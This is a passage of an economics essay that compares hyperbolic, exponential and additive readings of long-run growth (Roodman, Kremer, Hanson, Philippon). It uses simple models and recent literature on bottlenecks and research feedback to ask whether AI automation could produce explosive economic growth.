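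Charles Jones attributes the steady growth of the past two centuries to steady population growth. Roodman answers that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed steady. This reply is weaker than it seems, because technology depends on the number of researchers, which can grow much faster than the population when a rising share of people do research.

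In another version of the model, Roodman lets production use up natural resources, which otherwise renew themselves by 0.1% a year. The slow renewal at first brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. Then output grows so fast that it exhausts the resources and almost immediately falls to zero. People in the model do not change their behaviour as this happens, which Roodman recognises as unrealistic. But the simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not end in infinite output.

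He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that an infinity in a model points to a coming change of regime. The equation also treats innovations as spreading instantly, when they actually take time to adopt. These delays would keep output finite, though Roodman thinks it could still become enormous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems improve AI, acceleration would probably end once the rounds of improvement could not get any shorter.

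### Guesswork in the early figures

Most of the early population figures in both series come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes them as saying they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Kremer argues that random errors in the population estimates make his result harder to find. If an estimate is too low, growth after it will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of his finding. Systematic errors would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have expected bursts of growth followed by plateaus, and that expectation would not produce Kremer's pattern. He also finds that growth rises with population in three other sets of estimates. This adds less support than it might because, as Roodman notes, scholars have often copied or adjusted earlier estimates.

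GWP also requires estimates of income, and Roodman fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption builds part of the link between size and prosperity into the data. It also makes world income per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, when incomes in Europe probably rose because the Black Death had left fewer people to share the land.

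Roodman checks how much such errors matter by lowering or raising all the GWP figures, changing the oldest ones most, by a factor of about 2.7. The median explosion year moves only to 2050 or 2043. Because the check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, it cannot show whether growth came in separate bursts.

### Hanson's exponential eras

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) argues that growth did come in bursts. Hanson divides the past two million years into eras of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. A sum of four exponential curves misses the estimates of gross world product by 1.8% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10%. Hanson prefers a version with three eras and more flexible transitions, which misses by 1.7%. In that version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years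 under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

The comparison favours the exponentials partly because they are more flexible. Four exponentials, each with its own level and growth rate, have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. The oldest data are also very uncertain. Hanson uses an estimate of half a million people for around 750,000 BCE, but Roodman found that the land area and population density given in the estimate's source multiply to 9.65 million.

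Hanson's model has overpredicted recent growth too. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, but GWP took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson attributes this to a slow transition from farming to industry that is still under way.

Hanson calculates that if the next era speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, output would come to double every one to two weeks, possibly within a century. The calculation rests on only three earlier transitions, the first of which was from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies.

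Size may also matter in Hanson's account, because a transition to a faster kind of growth may be possible only once the economy is large enough. Roodman adds that the economy would also reach infinity at a finite date if it went through an endless series of ever-faster eras, even if growth within each era were exponential.

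## Whether the two readings conflict, and what each implies for AI

Much of the disagreement between the three authors comes from what they measure.

| Author | Quantity | Place | Years | Fitted shape | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippon | TFP | US and 22 other countries; Britain before 1914 | 1890–2019; 1600–1914 | Straight lines with rare breaks | Growth rates fall towards zero until the next break |
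| Kremer | Population | World | 1,000,000 BCE–1990 | Hyperbolic until birth rates fell | Population growth slows as incomes rise |
| Roodman | GWP | World | 10,000 BCE–2019 | Hyperbolic with random shocks | Median explosion year of 2047 |

Neither Philippon nor Roodman tests the other's model. Philippon compares straight lines only with exponential curves. A hyperbola would presumably have overshot post-war TFP by even more than an exponential did, because it bends upwards more sharply. Roodman treats the world economy as a single quantity and does not model TFP in the leading countries separately.

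Over several centuries the two readings largely agree. Each of Philippon's breaks raised the yearly increase in TFP as a share of its level, so in his account too the percentage growth rate has risen over the long run. He thinks these breaks are the main reason the historical series curves upwards. He also warns against extending his straight lines into the past, because today's high productivity implies a fairly recent break.

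Both sides also doubt that growth naturally settles at a constant percentage rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes income per person in the leading economies as having grown at a constant percentage rate for 150 years. Philippon thinks the usual evidence for this, a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart of US income per person, contains little information. A quadratic curve fits the same 130 years slightly better, and the exponential curve is off by about $8,000, or 13%, at the end of the period.

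The two readings conflict over the decades since 1930 and over the future. Population growth is slowing, and in Philippon's model capital cannot keep growing faster than TFP and the workforce allow. If TFP also keeps rising by the same amount each year, world growth will slow once poorer countries have caught up. The world can follow Roodman's curve only if something makes growth speed up again.

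### When output produced more researchers

The same research equation can produce either a straight line or a hyperbola, depending on whether population responds to technology. With φ at 0 and λ at 1, a constant population raises the level of technology by the same amount each year. In Kremer's pre-industrial world, where population rises with technology, the growth rate of population would rise with roughly the 2/3 power of population, so a population ten times as large would grow about 4.6 times as fast. When Kremer includes capital and gives land a weight of a tenth, the exponent rises to 0.9 and the factor to about 8.

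Philippon's own equation allows for this too, since his yearly steps grow if the number of researchers does. He suggests two ways the steps could stay equal even as the number of researchers grows. The first comes from a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which a larger population produces a wider variety of goods but not faster growth. The second, which appears only in a footnote, is to treat TFP as the logarithm of knowledge. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, knowledge eventually does too, and its logarithm then rises by the same amount each year.

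Charles Jones has proposed a reason why this might happen. In his account, researchers draw ideas at random and only the best one matters. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, the number of draws has to grow exponentially to raise the quality of the best idea by equal steps.

Productivity could rise additively today even if population and output grew hyperbolically in the past, before birth rates fell and higher output stopped leading to more workers. That explains only part of the change, though, because the number of researchers kept growing quickly.

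### More research for each equal step

Research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, which amounts to a more than thirtyfold increase. Yet Philippon finds no change in the size of the US step after 1933. If research effort produced those steps, a step took over thirty times as much research at the end of the period as at the start.

That suggests strong diminishing returns. In the research equation, the steps stay equal only if growth in R^λ exactly offsets the decline in A^φ. With λ at 3/4 and TFP growing by 1.45% a year, the post-war US average, φ must be about −0.75 × 4.3/1.45, or −2.2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a similar φ of −2, though with λ at 1. Both figures would be too negative if formal research is a poor measure of total research.

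The best-known example comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require 18 times as much research as it did in the 1970s. They conclude that research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Guzey and colleagues reply that the number of transistors added per researcher rose a great deal, so the conclusion depends on expecting exponential growth. Philippon takes this point seriously but does not claim that additive growth solves the puzzle. If more researchers should mean faster progress, we still need to explain why they didn't produce larger steps.

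### If machines did all the work

AI could restore the link from output to research, because an economy can build more machines far faster than people can raise more children. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose machines do all production and all research, so that output is A·K. The economy reinvests a share s of its output, and each machine adds the same absolute amount, c, to technology every year:

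dK/dt = s·A·K

dA/dt = c·K

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dA = (s/c)·A. With a suitable choice of c, this means K = (s/2c)·A², and substituting that into the second equation gives:

dA/dt = (s/2)·A²

This is a hyperbola, and A becomes infinite after 2/(s·A₀) years, where A₀ is its starting value. If s is 0.25 and A₀ is 1/3 (three units of capital per unit of yearly output), that takes 24 years. Output growth starts at 12.5% a year and passes 30% after about 14 years. Growth explodes in this example even though no discovery makes the next one easier, because output is invested in more machines, which do the research.

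The result changes with the assumptions about research. All the rows below use the same s and A₀.

| Research assumption | Initial TFP growth | Output growth passes 30% | TFP becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine adds an equal amount (φ = 0, λ = 1) | 4.2% | Year 14 | Year 24 |
| Ideas get harder to find (φ = −2.2, λ = 3/4) | 1.5% | Year 45 | Year 67 |
| TFP is one-sixth of the natural logarithm of knowledge | 2.1% | Year 40 | Never |
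| TFP rises in equal steps, whatever machines do | 1.0% | About year 250 | Never |

In the second row, diminishing returns delay the infinity but do not remove it, and in these equations this holds for any fixed φ, however negative. Philippon's logarithm removes it, because research then gets harder faster than any power of A. But the growth rate still rises without limit, and it passes 30% slightly earlier than in the second row. So whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to whether it predicts explosive growth.

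In the last row, machines do all production but have no effect on research. Growth still speeds up, though very slowly, because each rise in TFP makes reinvestment more productive and no fixed supply of labour holds it back.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out depreciation and assume that machines can do everything from the first day. If machines wore out at 5% a year, initial capital growth would fall from 8.3% to 3.3%, and the first row would reach infinity in about year 30 instead of year 24.

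More detailed models give similar results. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of research and growth generally predict explosive growth if reinvesting output can increase the labour supply. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that growth would rise dramatically even if machines took over only production.

### Bottlenecks

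The most serious objection to these calculations is that machines might still be unable to do some tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that the remaining tasks could hold back the whole economy, even if there were few of them, though they accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti work out how strong this effect could be. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a given share of GDP, total output would be multiplied by:

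(1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Making half of all paid labour, or a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. The result depends heavily on σ, and past evidence on σ may not hold for machines that can take over whole jobs.

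They also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always requires people.

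If people always have to do 5% of tasks, perfect automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

The historical pattern is less certain than these figures suggest. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call "heroic". If automation happened at half the estimated rate, the advantage of machines over workers could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. Their version for American business is also close to the border between steady and explosive growth. Growth explodes when their measure of the total strength of the feedback is above 1, and for American business it is 0.95.

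Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, objects that his model automates tasks too slowly. By the time of the post, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%.

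Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give the most direct reply to the bottleneck argument. They model research in several sectors, with two kinds of feedback. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

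They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, but Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once no weak links remain. The two sides mostly disagree about how quickly and completely AI will take over the remaining tasks.

Existing evidence doesn't show which side is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says economists still have to estimate how strong feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself once higher output pays for more research. It says they also need to measure the returns to research when the economy is not growing steadily, which is the situation rapid automation would create.

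Extending past estimates to millions of automated researchers raises a further problem. Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can only divide a problem into so many useful tasks at once. The article still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but possibly a later one.

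### AI as the next break in the line

If AI automates many tasks but leaves important bottlenecks, it may resemble electricity more than a self-reproducing workforce. Philippon's model allows for this, because a new general-purpose technology can raise the amount that productivity increases each year. He suggests that such a technology is one that works well with a large share of existing ideas. While it spreads, growth looks as if new ideas were multiplying the old ones instead of adding to them.

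A break as large as the one in 1930 would raise TFP growth to about 3.3% a year. Once capital had adjusted, output per hour would grow by 3.3/0.7, or about 4.7%, a year. TFP would then keep rising by the same amount each year from a higher level, so growth in output per hour would fall to about 3.5% after ten years and 2.4% after thirty.

Explosive growth of 30% a year would require TFP growth of 21% if hours stayed constant, so the new break would have to be more than six times as large as the one in 1930. If the 1930 break was worth 4.4%, as in the 2023 draft, the new break would still have to be almost five times as large. Relative to TFP at the time, the step after 1830 was about 2.3 times the step after 1650, and the step after 1930 was about four times the one after 1830. Another increase of that size would be remarkable but would not raise output growth to 30%.

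This arithmetic assumes that AI changes only the size of the step. Philippon's only remark on AI in the 2022 paper, an exception for "a true AI revolution", suggests that it might do more. He does not apply his microscope example to AI, but AI that designs better AI would close the loop that he says exponential growth requires. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that older technologies had feedback loops too, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips.

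Recent US productivity growth has been strong but not unusual enough to settle the question. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March 2026, the Bureau had revised average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

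Philippon's figures for 2020 imply that output per hour should now be growing by about 1.2% a year under the additive model and 1.7% under the exponential one. Actual growth has been higher than both, which counts slightly against the additive forecast. But these figures measure output per hour, not TFP, so heavy investment could explain part of the gap. The period is also too short to distinguish the models, and growth remains well below the 4.7% that another break like the one in 1930 would produce. If a break in the 2020s took as long to recognise as the last two, it might not be clear until the 2040s.
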